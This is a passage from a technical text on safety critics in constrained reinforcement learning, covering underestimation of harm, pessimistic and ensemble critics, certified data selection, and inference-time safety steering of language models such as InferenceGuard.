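| 1 | 0.060 | 31% |

Fully correlated errors remove the bias that comes from having many options, so ten candidates are no more dangerous than one, but the critic is no more accurate. When the shared error is an underestimate, all ten paths pass together, and comparing them does not reveal the error. The bias from the limit also remains, since the estimates that pass still average 0.037.

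### Bias at the choice and bias in training

So far the critic has been finished and the agent has only used it. The bias then affects one decision at a time and leaves the critic unchanged. During training, the low estimate can become the target for an earlier state. A critic that learns best-achievable harm does this at every update:

y = c + γ × min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′)

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of the error for reward, where the target contains a maximum, and the result for harm is its mirror image. Suppose n actions in the next state have equal true harm and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. On average, the n errors divide this range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the lowest lies one gap above −ε, at −ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1). After discounting, the target is too low by

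γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and γ at 0.9, errors of up to about 0.008 in either direction are enough to lower the target by 0.005. As calculated in an earlier section, bootstrapping can increase a bias of that size to 0.05, the robot's whole limit.

Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal past an obstacle. The highest possible reward was 1, yet with one type of network the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more. With their best method, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98.

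When a critic learns the harm expected under a given policy, its target uses the policy's next action and takes no minimum over actions. If the policy is fixed, training does not create this bias. But if the policy is also learning to reduce predicted harm, it gradually moves towards actions whose harm the critic underestimates, and the targets are then computed from those actions. The policy's updates therefore still minimise predicted harm over actions, but more slowly than a minimum in the target would.

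Experience corrects underestimates of harm more reliably than overestimates, because the agent avoids actions that look more dangerous than they are and may never learn that they are safer. It does try actions that look safer than they are, and the resulting harm eventually raises the estimate. Overestimates of reward are corrected in the same way, but the agent loses only some reward in the process, whereas correcting an underestimate of harm involves safety violations.

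### Ranking rewards and meeting a harm limit

Methods for learning reward values have had to deal with selection bias for decades, so a designer might simply reuse them for harm. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that harm estimates are less tolerant of error. Applied to a safety filter, the argument is:

1. To choose among permitted actions, the agent only has to rank their reward values correctly. Adding 5 to every Q_r changes nothing.
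2. The filter compares each Q_h with a fixed limit. Subtracting 0.02 from every Q_h preserves the ranking, but lets through every action with a true harm between 0.05 and 0.07.
3. Learned estimates do contain errors that shift many values in the same direction, and selection shifts harm estimates downwards.
4. Harm estimates therefore have to be right in absolute size, whereas reward values can be far off and still lead to good choices.

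Wu and colleagues argue that in the Lagrangian method, a small underestimate of cost can push the penalty weight λ in the wrong direction. If the true total cost is 26, the limit is 25 and the critic estimates 24, λ falls when it should rise. Engineers who set λ by counting actual collisions, as the delivery robot's engineers did, avoid this particular mistake.

The argument depends on the decision rule. With a single penalised score and a fixed λ, subtracting 0.02 from every Q_h raises all the scores equally and leaves the choice of action unchanged, so only differences in harm matter. Under this rule, reward values need the correct scale as well as the correct order. With λ at 20, the delivery robot takes the main road. If the critic doubled every reward value, the shortcut would score 24.1 and the main road 23.7, so the robot would take the shortcut solely because of the reward error.

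Selection bias can change even the ranking of rewards, because it is larger in states with many similar actions. With γ at 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, a state 20 steps away is worth 0.122 and one 19 steps away is worth 0.135. If only the farther state's estimate were 0.02 too high, their order would reverse. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, in the unfavourable conditions they analysed, an agent with five actions and a path of 60 steps needs errors below about 0.009 to learn the best route.

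Harm estimates do not always need to be accurate in absolute terms either. When no action meets the limit and the agent takes the least harmful one, it only needs to rank the actions correctly. Overestimating harm can also be unsafe, since it can trigger a fallback such as stopping in the middle of a crossing. The argument is strongest for a fixed limit with a reliable fallback, where an underestimate lets the agent violate the limit and an overestimate only reduces reward.

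As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate sceptically and moving it towards what the decision maker expected beforehand. Suppose the robot's engineers know that paths past pedestrians have an average harm of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The critic's noise is twice as large, so Bayes' rule gives the estimate a weight of only 0.2. An estimate of 0.029 then becomes 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.031 = 0.054, and the filter rejects it. The correction makes the sizes of the estimates realistic but leaves the order of the ten paths unchanged, because every estimate moves by the same rule. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know the right expectation beforehand. If the engineers wrongly believed the average was 0.03, the same correction would make dangerous paths look safer.

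### Underestimated cost in trained agents

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) checked whether critics underestimate harm in practice. They tested two standard algorithms, the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which makes small changes to the policy while trying to keep its expected cost within the limit. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's estimates for various states with the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost across the tasks.

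Wu and colleagues had earlier found severe underestimation in another Lagrangian method, one that reuses old data, by comparing its estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. These comparisons show that the estimates were too low, but not how much of the error came from selection. A critic's estimates can also stay too low because costs are rare and their effect spreads slowly through the estimates. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, even a deliberately raised estimate was too low early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of costs.

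Gao and colleagues' correction, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited. When the agent comes near one of them, the method adds an extra cost to the critic's training target:

y = c + β × c_memory + γ × Q_h(s′, a′)

To calculate c_memory, the method finds the ten stored states most similar to the present one. Each contributes 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001), which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of these contributions, rescaled to keep training stable, and the factor β controls its strength. The method compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost of recent runs, then raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers β if the estimate was too high. The formula for β also contains a term that shrinks as training continues, so the extra cost eventually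 disappears.

In tests on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, MICE broke the cost limit much less than the existing methods while earning similar or higher reward. Each method had six training runs. In the running tasks, MICE's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Its estimates were also much closer to the true costs, and their error approached zero.

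Replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and an extra cost of 5 led to more violations than one of 3. A fixed addition raises harm estimates everywhere but gives the policy no information about which places to avoid, so the estimates need the right order as well as the right absolute size.

MICE has to visit unsafe states before it can store them in its memory, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge would be too dangerous in driving. They suggest filling the memory from recorded data instead. They also prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof covers values stored in a table, where noise averages out. A neural network's estimates may still be wrong after the extra cost has faded.

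### Upper bounds on cost

An older approach estimates how uncertain the critic is and adds a margin. Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four or six cost critics on the same data from different random starting points. It then uses

Q_upper = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If four critics estimate an action's harm at 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the mean is 0.045 and the standard deviation is about 0.011. With k at 0.5, the value in most of their experiments, the upper bound is 0.051, just above the delivery robot's limit.

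CAL uses the upper bound to update the policy and the penalty weight λ. Each critic's training target uses an ordinary prediction without the margin, because a margin in every target would build up through bootstrapping, as a downward bias does. CAL also adds a squared penalty for exceeding the limit, which steadies the policy. As the agent gathers more data about a stable policy, the critics' predictions converge and the margin shrinks.

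Setting k to 0 led to significantly more violations, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned a policy that met the limit. A larger k generally reduced the safety cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. Wu and colleagues then used CAL to place bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return. Even with the margin, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases in the last of four weeks, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them.

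A simpler option is to train two critics and use the higher harm estimate. Designers often use the lower of two estimates for reward, but reusing that code for harm would make the system less cautious. The table compares the options for the robot's paths, with a limit of 0.05. It assumes that each critic's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Estimate used by the filter | One path with harm 0.06 passes | At least one of ten such paths passes | One path with harm 0.04 passes |
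|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 31% | 97.5% | 69% |
| Lower of two critics | 52% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Higher of two critics | 10% | 63% | 48% |
| Mean of four critics | 16% | 82% | 84% |
| Mean of four plus 0.5 standard deviations | 4% | 36% | 58% |

Averaging rejects more bad paths and accepts more good ones. The margin then improves safety but rejects some good paths. Real critics do worse than these figures because they share training data and therefore some of their errors. When Gao and colleagues used the higher of two critics' cost estimates on two navigation tasks, underestimation decreased but did not disappear. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the critics. MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs.

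The safe direction also depends on which operation creates the bias. A minimum over actions pushes noisy estimates down, but the maximum over time in a worst-point equation tends to push them up. Chen and colleagues therefore used the lower of two critics for their humanoid robot.

### Choosing with one estimate and checking with another

Selection bias arises because the same error affects both the choice of an action and the estimate of its harm. A double estimator separates the two by using one set of data to choose the action and an independent set to estimate its value. *Double Q-learning* applies this to reward, and *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a version that swaps the two sets and averages the results to reduce noise.

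Suppose the robot uses critic A to pick the path with the lowest predicted harm from the ten, then uses critic B to check it. Critic A's estimate for the chosen path averages 0.029. Critic B's estimate averages the correct 0.06 because its errors did not influence the choice, so the path passes 31% of the time instead of 97.5%. This benefit depends on using critic B only once per decision. If the robot responds to each rejection by checking the next path, until one passes or all ten have been checked, the chance that one passes returns to 97.5%.

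A double estimator is also biased when the true harms differ, but it overestimates the lowest harm instead of underestimating it. Suppose two paths have true harms of 0.04 and 0.06. If critic A selects the wrong path 24% of the time, critic B's estimate for the selected path averages 0.76 × 0.04 + 0.24 × 0.06 = 0.045. The true minimum is 0.040, and the lower of two estimates from a single critic averages 0.036. For reward, the same mistake makes the double estimator too low, so both errors are on the side of caution.

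The double estimator is slightly further from the truth in this example, which agrees with van Hasselt's proof that its bias can be larger than the single estimator's. Van Hasselt also discusses a test in which researchers tuned a classifier with a real error rate of 50%. The lowest error rate they measured was 41.7%, and the double estimate was 54.2%. For most problems of interest, no estimator is unbiased in every case, so a designer has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating is safer. *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) explains that taking the smaller of the single and double estimates can lower reward values further. For harm, the cautious choice is the larger of the two estimates.

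The same separation works outside reinforcement learning. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies planning problems in which a solution must satisfy its constraints in, say, 90% of possible scenarios. The standard method searches for a good solution that meets this requirement on a sample of scenarios, but the result often fails on new ones. The paper's method generates candidates first, then tests them on a separate, much larger set of scenarios. A stricter version met the requirement on every test problem, with an average loss of at most 0.64% against the best known solutions.

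An independent check loses its value if the agent keeps reusing it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their instructions and kept the versions that did better on the same test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half did not improve the final results over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

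For a safety critic, fresh data means outcomes that influenced neither the policy nor the choice of action. Two critics trained on the same recorded runs only partly meet this condition, and they are most likely to both be wrong about actions that are rare in those runs.

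## Unfamiliar actions, rare violations and pessimistic estimates

A critic can be badly wrong about an action unlike any in its training data. Suppose the delivery robot has driven along a street thousands of times at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, with collision risks of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. A critic that extrapolates linearly from these speeds predicts a risk of 0.03 at 3 metres per second. The true risk is 0.40, because at that speed the robot cannot stop within the range of its sensors. If the risk limit is 0.05, the safety filter lets the robot drive at 3 metres per second because the predicted risk is below the limit.

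This is an extrapolation error, an error on inputs outside the training data. A hundred times as many trips at the three recorded speeds would cut the random error in the measured risks to a tenth, but the critic would still predict 0.03 for the higher speed. Five critics that extended the same line would all predict 0.03 too. The engineers need data from faster trips or other information, such as the robot's braking distance.

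Bootstrapping spreads extrapolation errors to familiar actions. The training target for a recorded action contains Q_h(s′, a′), and the current policy may choose an a′ that nobody recorded in s′. An agent that is still acting can correct the error through experience, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, warn that agents trained naively on such recordings often exploit gaps in the data because the value estimates there are too optimistic.

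### Safe behaviour produces little data about harm

Violations are rare even for familiar actions. The robot needs 59 trips without a collision to show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.05, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.001.

A safe agent also stops producing the examples its critic needs. If the robot stores its last 1,000 trips, they include about 300 collisions if it always took the shortcut and about 20 if it always took the main road, none of them in the lane. As the network trains on other places, its estimate for the lane can drift. If the estimate falls below the limit, the robot will take the shortcut again.

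Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, address this by storing safe and unsafe experience separately. Each training batch draws a fixed share from both stores, so the critic keeps training on old failures after the policy has stopped causing them. The fixed share also changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose 2% of recorded states lead to a violation but half of each batch comes from the unsafe store. This multiplies the odds of a violation in the training data by 49, so a classifier would predict 50% for a state with a true risk of 2%, and 4.7% for one with a true risk of 0.1%. The designer has to correct the output or choose a limit that suits the new scale.

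Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns by acting and its only safety signal is whether it has failed. The simulators, recorded violations and graded measures of harm described earlier can reduce the number of real failures.

### Raising the estimate for proposed actions

Pessimistic methods deliberately overestimate harm where the data are thin. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's training loss:

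loss = α × {E_data[Q_h(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_h(s, a)]} + ½ × E_data[(Q_h(s, a) − y)²]

The first term lowers predicted harm for recorded actions and raises it for actions the current policy proposes in the same states. These two effects cancel when the policy proposes each action as often as it occurs in the data. The last term is the usual squared error against the target y.

For estimates stored in a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows where each estimate settles:

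Q_h(s, a) = y + α × [π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1]

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action and β(a | s) is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose α is 0.01. If the robot's older policies took a turning on 2% of visits and the current one takes it on 50%, the estimate rises by 0.01 × (25 − 1) = 0.24, far above the limit of 0.05. If π and β are equal, the estimate does not change. If the action made up 50% of the data and the policy now takes it 25% of the time, the estimate falls by 0.005. The method can therefore slightly underestimate the harm of actions the policy takes less often than they appear in the data, although the average adjustment over the policy's own choices is never negative.

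The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the least predicted harm. The threshold that an action should meet depends on recent experience:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (limit − recent failure rate)

With γ at 0.99, a limit of 0.05 and a recent failure rate of 0.03, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative, so no probability can meet it.

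Bharadhwaj and colleagues also restrict how far the policy can change in one update, and prove that with high probability the new policy's chance of failure is at most

limit + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the harm an action adds, so more pessimism lowers the bound. δ is the largest allowed policy change, and ε is the largest average harm that the new policy's actions add in any state. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at only 0.001, the last term is already 1.4, and a bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative. In five simulated robot domains, the method still reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

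### Raising the estimate for generated examples

The offline method of Tao and colleagues selects its targets for pessimism more directly. It first scores every recorded step by the highest cost in the next stretch of the run, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. It marks a step as unsafe if the score is above 0.5, which means that a violation follows within 13 steps if each violation has a cost of 1.

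The researchers then train a generative network to produce state–action pairs that match a requested score and remaining cost. A classifier picks out the generated pairs that look unsafe. To obtain unfamiliar pairs, they request scores and costs outside the recorded range and keep the results that the network reconstructs poorly. The cost critic then minimises its usual squared error subject to a condition:

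average Q_h over the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs ≥ a chosen threshold

A corresponding condition keeps the reward value of those pairs below a ceiling. The upward pressure on the estimates stops once their average reaches the threshold, unlike the pressure from the term in Conservative Safety Critics. A few very high estimates can bring the average up to the threshold while the estimates for other dangerous pairs stay low. An unfamiliar action that the generator never produces gets no direct correction.

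The method stayed within the cost limit on all nine simulated tasks. Its average cost was 8% of the limit and its average normalised reward was 0.72. The only methods with higher average reward, at 0.74 and 0.76, exceeded the limit on average. When trained on a quarter of the data from a driving simulator, the method still met the limit, while a policy that imitated only the safe runs did not.

Tao and colleagues also varied the threshold score above which a step counts as unsafe. A lower threshold makes the method more pessimistic. The table gives normalised reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit.

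| Score that counts as unsafe | Car driving in a circle | Robot reaching goals among hazards | Four-legged robot with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

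Some pessimism was necessary, since every task exceeded its limit at a score of 0.95. Beyond a certain point, more pessimism greatly reduced reward and added little safety. The four-legged robot was already at 7% of its limit with a score of 0.50, and lowering the score to 0.10 removed all its reward.

### What inflated estimates do to learning

Pessimism can also slow learning, according to *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026). Many policies learn from the slope of Q_h, which is how predicted harm changes as the action changes. If a critic raises its estimate to about 0.9 for both dangerous and unfamiliar actions, the slope between them is almost zero, and the policy cannot learn which way to adjust its actions. In safe areas, false slopes can pull the policy away from reward.

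The researchers compared critics' predictions with a map of true costs for a simulated car among twenty hazards. The mean squared error in the slope was 1.95 for a conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 0.10 for their own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic. But the conservative critic had the smallest error on the overall contrast between safe and hazardous areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. The evidence that pessimism blurs predicted costs therefore applies more to their local shape than to their broad division into safe and unsafe areas.

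Their remedy concentrates pessimism on recorded examples about which the critic is uncertain. For each example in a training batch, let g be the gradient of the critic's output, which lists how much the output changes with each of its parameters. The uncertainty is

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

where the sum covers the whole batch and δI is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If 100 examples share the same gradient, u is about 0.01 for each of them. If an example is unlike any other, u is close to 1. The method multiplies its pessimistic term by log(1 + u), and doubles this weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An isolated, costly example therefore gets a weight of about 1.39, compared with 0.01 for a cheap and familiar one.

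A second step is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. For the most uncertain examples, it averages the costs of similar recorded examples, giving more weight to the closest, and moves the critic's estimate a limited distance towards that average. This assumes that similar examples involve similar harm. If the delivery robot had a single recorded trip at 3 metres per second, the nearest examples would be slow, harmless trips, and their average would lower the estimated cost of the fast trip.

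The table shows the average cost over ten runs of each trained agent, then the share of those runs that completed the task. The cost limit was 5.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among 20 hazards | 31.2 / 100% | 27.0 / 100% | 20.2 / 100% |
| Press a button, easier version | 0 / 50% | 7.9 / 70% | 15.9 / 100% |
| Press a button, harder version | 0 / 0% | 14.1 / 80% | 13.6 / 100% |

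The new critic completed every task, but its average cost was about three to four times the limit on all of them. On the easier button task, its cost was twice that of the conservative critic. The ordinary critic produced the most extreme inaction, so pessimism is not the only reason a safe agent may stop doing its job. The paper's headline result, a reduction of about 40% in violations, was measured during training on the easier button task against an agent with no safety critic. During the same training, the conservative critic had a slightly lower cost than the new one.

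### Acting on the worst outcomes

Another cautious approach judges an action by its worst predicted outcomes instead of its average. A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of future cost instead of one number. Suppose one manoeuvre always has a cost of 4, while another has a cost of 0 95% of the time and 80 the other 5%. Both average 4, but the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 4 for the first and 40 for the second.

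Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use such critics to decide when a safety policy should take over from a policy that is learning to reach goals. They train the safety policy first, in simulation. Its critics predict how many steps it would need to return to a stable state and how close to failure it would come, and the switch uses the average of the worst 10% of these predictions. In one test, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, where doing nothing leads to failure. The safety policy took over when the predicted return time exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when it fell below 30.

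The cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 training steps, and none in some runs. It reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without protection, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track. With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals.

A critic's predicted distribution reflects the randomness of outcomes but not the critic's own lack of knowledge, so it can predict a narrow range of mild outcomes for an action it has never trained on. All the cart's mistakes with the 70 and 30 thresholds happened when the safety policy was already in control, so the switch had come too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed strongly just beforehand, which suggests that those situations had been rare in training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose that the switch should also respond to disagreement, but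 they did not test this.

### Whether disagreement should tighten or relax the limit

Critics that start from different random parameters tend to give similar estimates where data constrain them and different estimates elsewhere. Differing estimates are therefore a sign, though not a reliable one, that an action is unfamiliar. CAL, described earlier, becomes stricter when its critics' estimates differ, because a missed danger usually does more harm than a missed opportunity.

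Ju and colleagues' filter partly does the reverse. Their critics predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next 25 steps, or half a second. They learn from labels that record whether a fall followed within that time, with less weight on more distant falls. The filter averages the most pessimistic critics, so disagreement raises predicted harm and can trigger the filter sooner. But disagreement also weakens the correction that follows:

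change in action = −v × g / (‖g‖² + σ² / κ)

Here v is the amount by which the proposed action misses the safety condition (the excess), g is the slope of predicted harm with respect to the action, σ is the critics' standard deviation and κ is the penalty for leaving part of the condition unmet. Suppose the robot has a single motor command, with v = 0.4, g = 2 and κ = 0.25. When the critics agree, σ is 0 and the command changes by 0.2, which removes the whole excess. When σ is 1, the command changes by 0.1 and half the excess remains. When σ is 2, 80% of the excess remains.

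Ju and colleagues present this as a controlled relaxation for cases where the critics' estimates are uncertain or the robot cannot fully meet the condition. Another reason for the relaxation is that the correction follows the critics' slope, and when their estimates of harm differ, the slope may also point the wrong way. A large correction in the wrong direction could itself make a walking robot fall. The filter also relies on a straight-line approximation around the proposed action, which becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

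Whether an agent should tighten its limit when its critics disagree depends largely on whether it has a more reliable alternative to its proposed action. The delivery robot should tighten its limit because it can usually stop on the pavement. A robot in mid-stride cannot safely stop, and a strict filter may replace a well-practised step with an untested movement. A good recovery policy would strengthen the case for tightening, but only if it was also trained on the unfamiliar situation.

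In simulation, Ju and colleagues' robot completed more runs under motor noise and pushes than a robot with no filter or one whose learned filter looked only one step ahead. These comparisons tested the whole system, so they don't show whether relaxing the condition helped. A horizon of 50 steps generally did worse than one of 25, because the critic was harder to train and its estimates became overly cautious on unfamiliar ground.

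### Checking estimates on held-out runs

Pessimism and disagreement are indirect ways to guess how wrong a critic is. Researchers can also measure its errors using outcomes held out from training. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use such outcomes to guarantee the quality of an offline training set, and rejection thresholds for generated text are tuned in a similar way.

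Their method starts with a pool of recorded runs. A network learns from comparisons of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer, and gives every run a score. The method keeps the runs above some threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. To choose the threshold, someone labels 200 randomly drawn runs according to whether each one exceeded its cost budget. The guarantee limits the chance of a false certificate:

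P(the method issues a certificate and more than α of the selected runs are unsafe) ≤ δ

The main experiments set α at 0.25 and δ at 0.1. The method first tests the strictest selection, the top 15% of runs, then moves to looser ones until a test fails. In a pool of 1,000 runs, the top 15% contains 150 runs, about 30 of them labelled. If more than a quarter of the 150 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among the 30 would be below 10%, so the selection passes with four unsafe runs but not with five. The method therefore certifies a limit of 25% only if the observed unsafe rate is about 13% or lower.

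The proof assumes that the labelled runs are drawn uniformly at random from the pool, that their labels are correct, and that the scores and candidate thresholds are fixed before the draw. The scores need not be accurate, but with bad scores the method fails to produce a certificate more often. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the clip comparisons, the selections became less pure, but the rate of false certificates never exceeded δ.

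The guarantee covers the method's overall rate of false certificates, not the chance that a given certificate is false. For one simulated robot, almost every selection was too unsafe to certify. The method issued certificates in under 1% of repeated trials, and all of them were wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of safety when the method seldom issues one for similar data.

It also covers only the training runs, not the policy that learns from them. Policies trained with the method met their cost budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but only four of those tasks had a certificate. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, within the 25% limit, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. A policy that imitates recorded runs makes small mistakes that take it into states the recordings do not contain, where extrapolation errors return. Haroon and Fleming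 could guarantee the average cost of finished policies on ten tasks, but only by running each policy 2,000 more times.

They score whole runs because safety often depends on a sequence of actions. Suppose a corridor has ten steps, 20% of recorded runs are safe throughout, and the rest choose the safe action 70% of the time at each step, so 76% of all recorded actions are safe. A policy that imitates this mixture step by step gets through safely only about 6% of the time (0.76¹⁰), while a policy that imitates only the fully safe runs always gets through safely.

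The score comes from a state-only estimate, V(s). Haroon and Fleming compared it with an action-conditioned estimate, Q(s, a), trained on the same clip comparisons. The two estimates produced equally safe policies on four of five tasks. On a hopping task with few safe runs, the average cost was 29.1 with Q and 18 with V, against a budget of 20, but results on that task varied too much to be conclusive. Haroon and Fleming prefer V because it can be used to score a run from any policy, whereas Q is meaningful only for the kinds of action in its training data.

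That comparison concerned selecting recorded runs, which is a different task from choosing an action during operation. V(s) cannot rank two actions in the same state unless the agent can predict the state each one leads to. Ju and colleagues tried both a state-only critic and an action-conditioned critic on their four-legged robot, using a simulator to supply the next state for the state-only version. They preferred the action-conditioned critic, which was less sensitive to differences between the simulator and the conditions the robot encountered, and generalised better when those conditions changed.

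## Choosing tokens and responses in language models

In text generation, a state-only value estimate is enough to rank actions, because each action leads to a known state. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or a block of tokens, so the new state is always the old state with those tokens added. The policy is the model's probabilities for the next token, and it is the only source of chance.

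Harm usually depends on the finished response. "Here are the steps" is harmless by itself, but it could begin a recipe or instructions for a burglary. Researchers therefore define the value of a partial response as the chance that the finished response will be safe. Predicted harm, Q_h, is 1 minus that chance. Q_h is policy-conditioned because the chance is calculated for a response that the model finishes in its usual way.

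### InferenceGuard: choosing block by block

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process. A learned cost model scores harm, and a learned reward model scores the helpfulness of the finished response. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and steers its output during generation. It tracks the remaining safety budget as Sootla and colleagues' method does.

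The critic is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. Its inputs are the remaining budget and the language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. One output estimates whether the response will finish within budget, and the other estimates the quality of the finished response.

To train the critic, the researchers had the base model write five complete responses to each training prompt and used the outcomes as Monte Carlo targets. Using complete responses kept quality and safety separate. Bootstrapping would have combined quality and the penalty for exceeding the budget in a single value, so changing the penalty would have required a new critic. Complete samples are also easier to collect here than in robotics, because the base model needs only about a second per response and an unsafe response does no damage when only a scoring program reads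 it.

When answering a prompt, InferenceGuard writes 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. With higher scores better, each candidate's score is:

- its quality, if the response is finished and within budget
- its predicted quality, if it is unfinished and the critic's estimated chance of finishing within budget is above 0.5
- −n, a large penalty, in all other cases

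If every block receives the penalty, the method samples again and excludes, at each position, the tokens that the failed blocks used there. If the second round also fails, it continues with the blocks it has. A simpler version has no critic and applies the cost model directly to unfinished text.

Working in blocks matters for budget tracking. Ji and colleagues also tried budget tracking with methods that choose one token at a time, and it did not help, because the budget doesn't affect those methods until it runs out. By then, they cannot change the tokens they have already chosen.

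InferenceGuard was tested on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The table gives the share of responses within budget, the average reward and the seconds per response. Best-of-200 generates 200 whole responses and picks the one with the highest score. Beam search extends the most promising partial responses.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
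| Base model | 29.47% / 6.15 / 1.1 | 75.89% / 5.83 / 1.2 |
| Best-of-200 with a penalty weight | 54.2% / 5.25 / 58 | 85.8% / 6.61 / 58 |
| Beam search with a penalty weight | 50.19% / 6.58 / 32 | 87.35% / 8.63 / 64 |
| Beam search with a budget | 58.89% / 8.29 / 39 | 97.36% / 10.31 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% / 7.08 / 65 | 99.7% / 10.26 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% / 6.81 / 71 | 100% / 10.27 / 39 |

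InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models. On Alpaca, its critic added only about 3 percentage points, less than half of its lead over beam search with a budget. Without the critic, InferenceGuard differs from that beam search mainly in retrying when every block fails. The safety gain on Alpaca also came with somewhat lower reward, and each response took about 65 times as long as an ordinary one.

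### Why a proof of certain safety allows a rate of 91%

Ji and colleagues extend Sootla and colleagues' guarantee to language models, proving that the optimal policy is "almost surely" safe (safe with probability 1). The proof assigns infinite cost to any response that exceeds the budget. A policy with any chance of writing such a response would have an infinite average cost, so a policy with a finite average cost never writes one.

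InferenceGuard only approximates that optimal policy. It can choose only among blocks that the base model generates. If 1% of the base model's continuations were safe, 128 independent samples would miss all of them 28% of the time. The critic can also rate a block as safe when it leads to an unsafe response, partly because it was trained on text the base model generated without steering. If both rounds of sampling fail, the method still has to return a response. The finite penalty n is a smaller problem. By the end, the cost model has scored the whole response, so any penalty larger than the differences in quality ranks every response within budget above every response that exceeds it.

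The cost model that guided the search also scored the responses behind the 100% safety rate on Beaver, so a harmful response that it rated as harmless would count as safe. Selection bias makes such errors more likely when the search chooses the best of many blocks. Ji and colleagues leave testing on prompts designed to defeat safeguards for future work.

### Removing single tokens

InferenceGuard looks for the best response it can find, even when the model's ordinary response would have been safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to leave safe responses alone, since any change may make them less helpful or less fluent. Like SQRL, their method blocks every option whose predicted harm exceeds a limit d and scales up the others:

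π_d(y | s) = π(y | s) / Z if Q_h(s, y) ≤ d, and 0 otherwise

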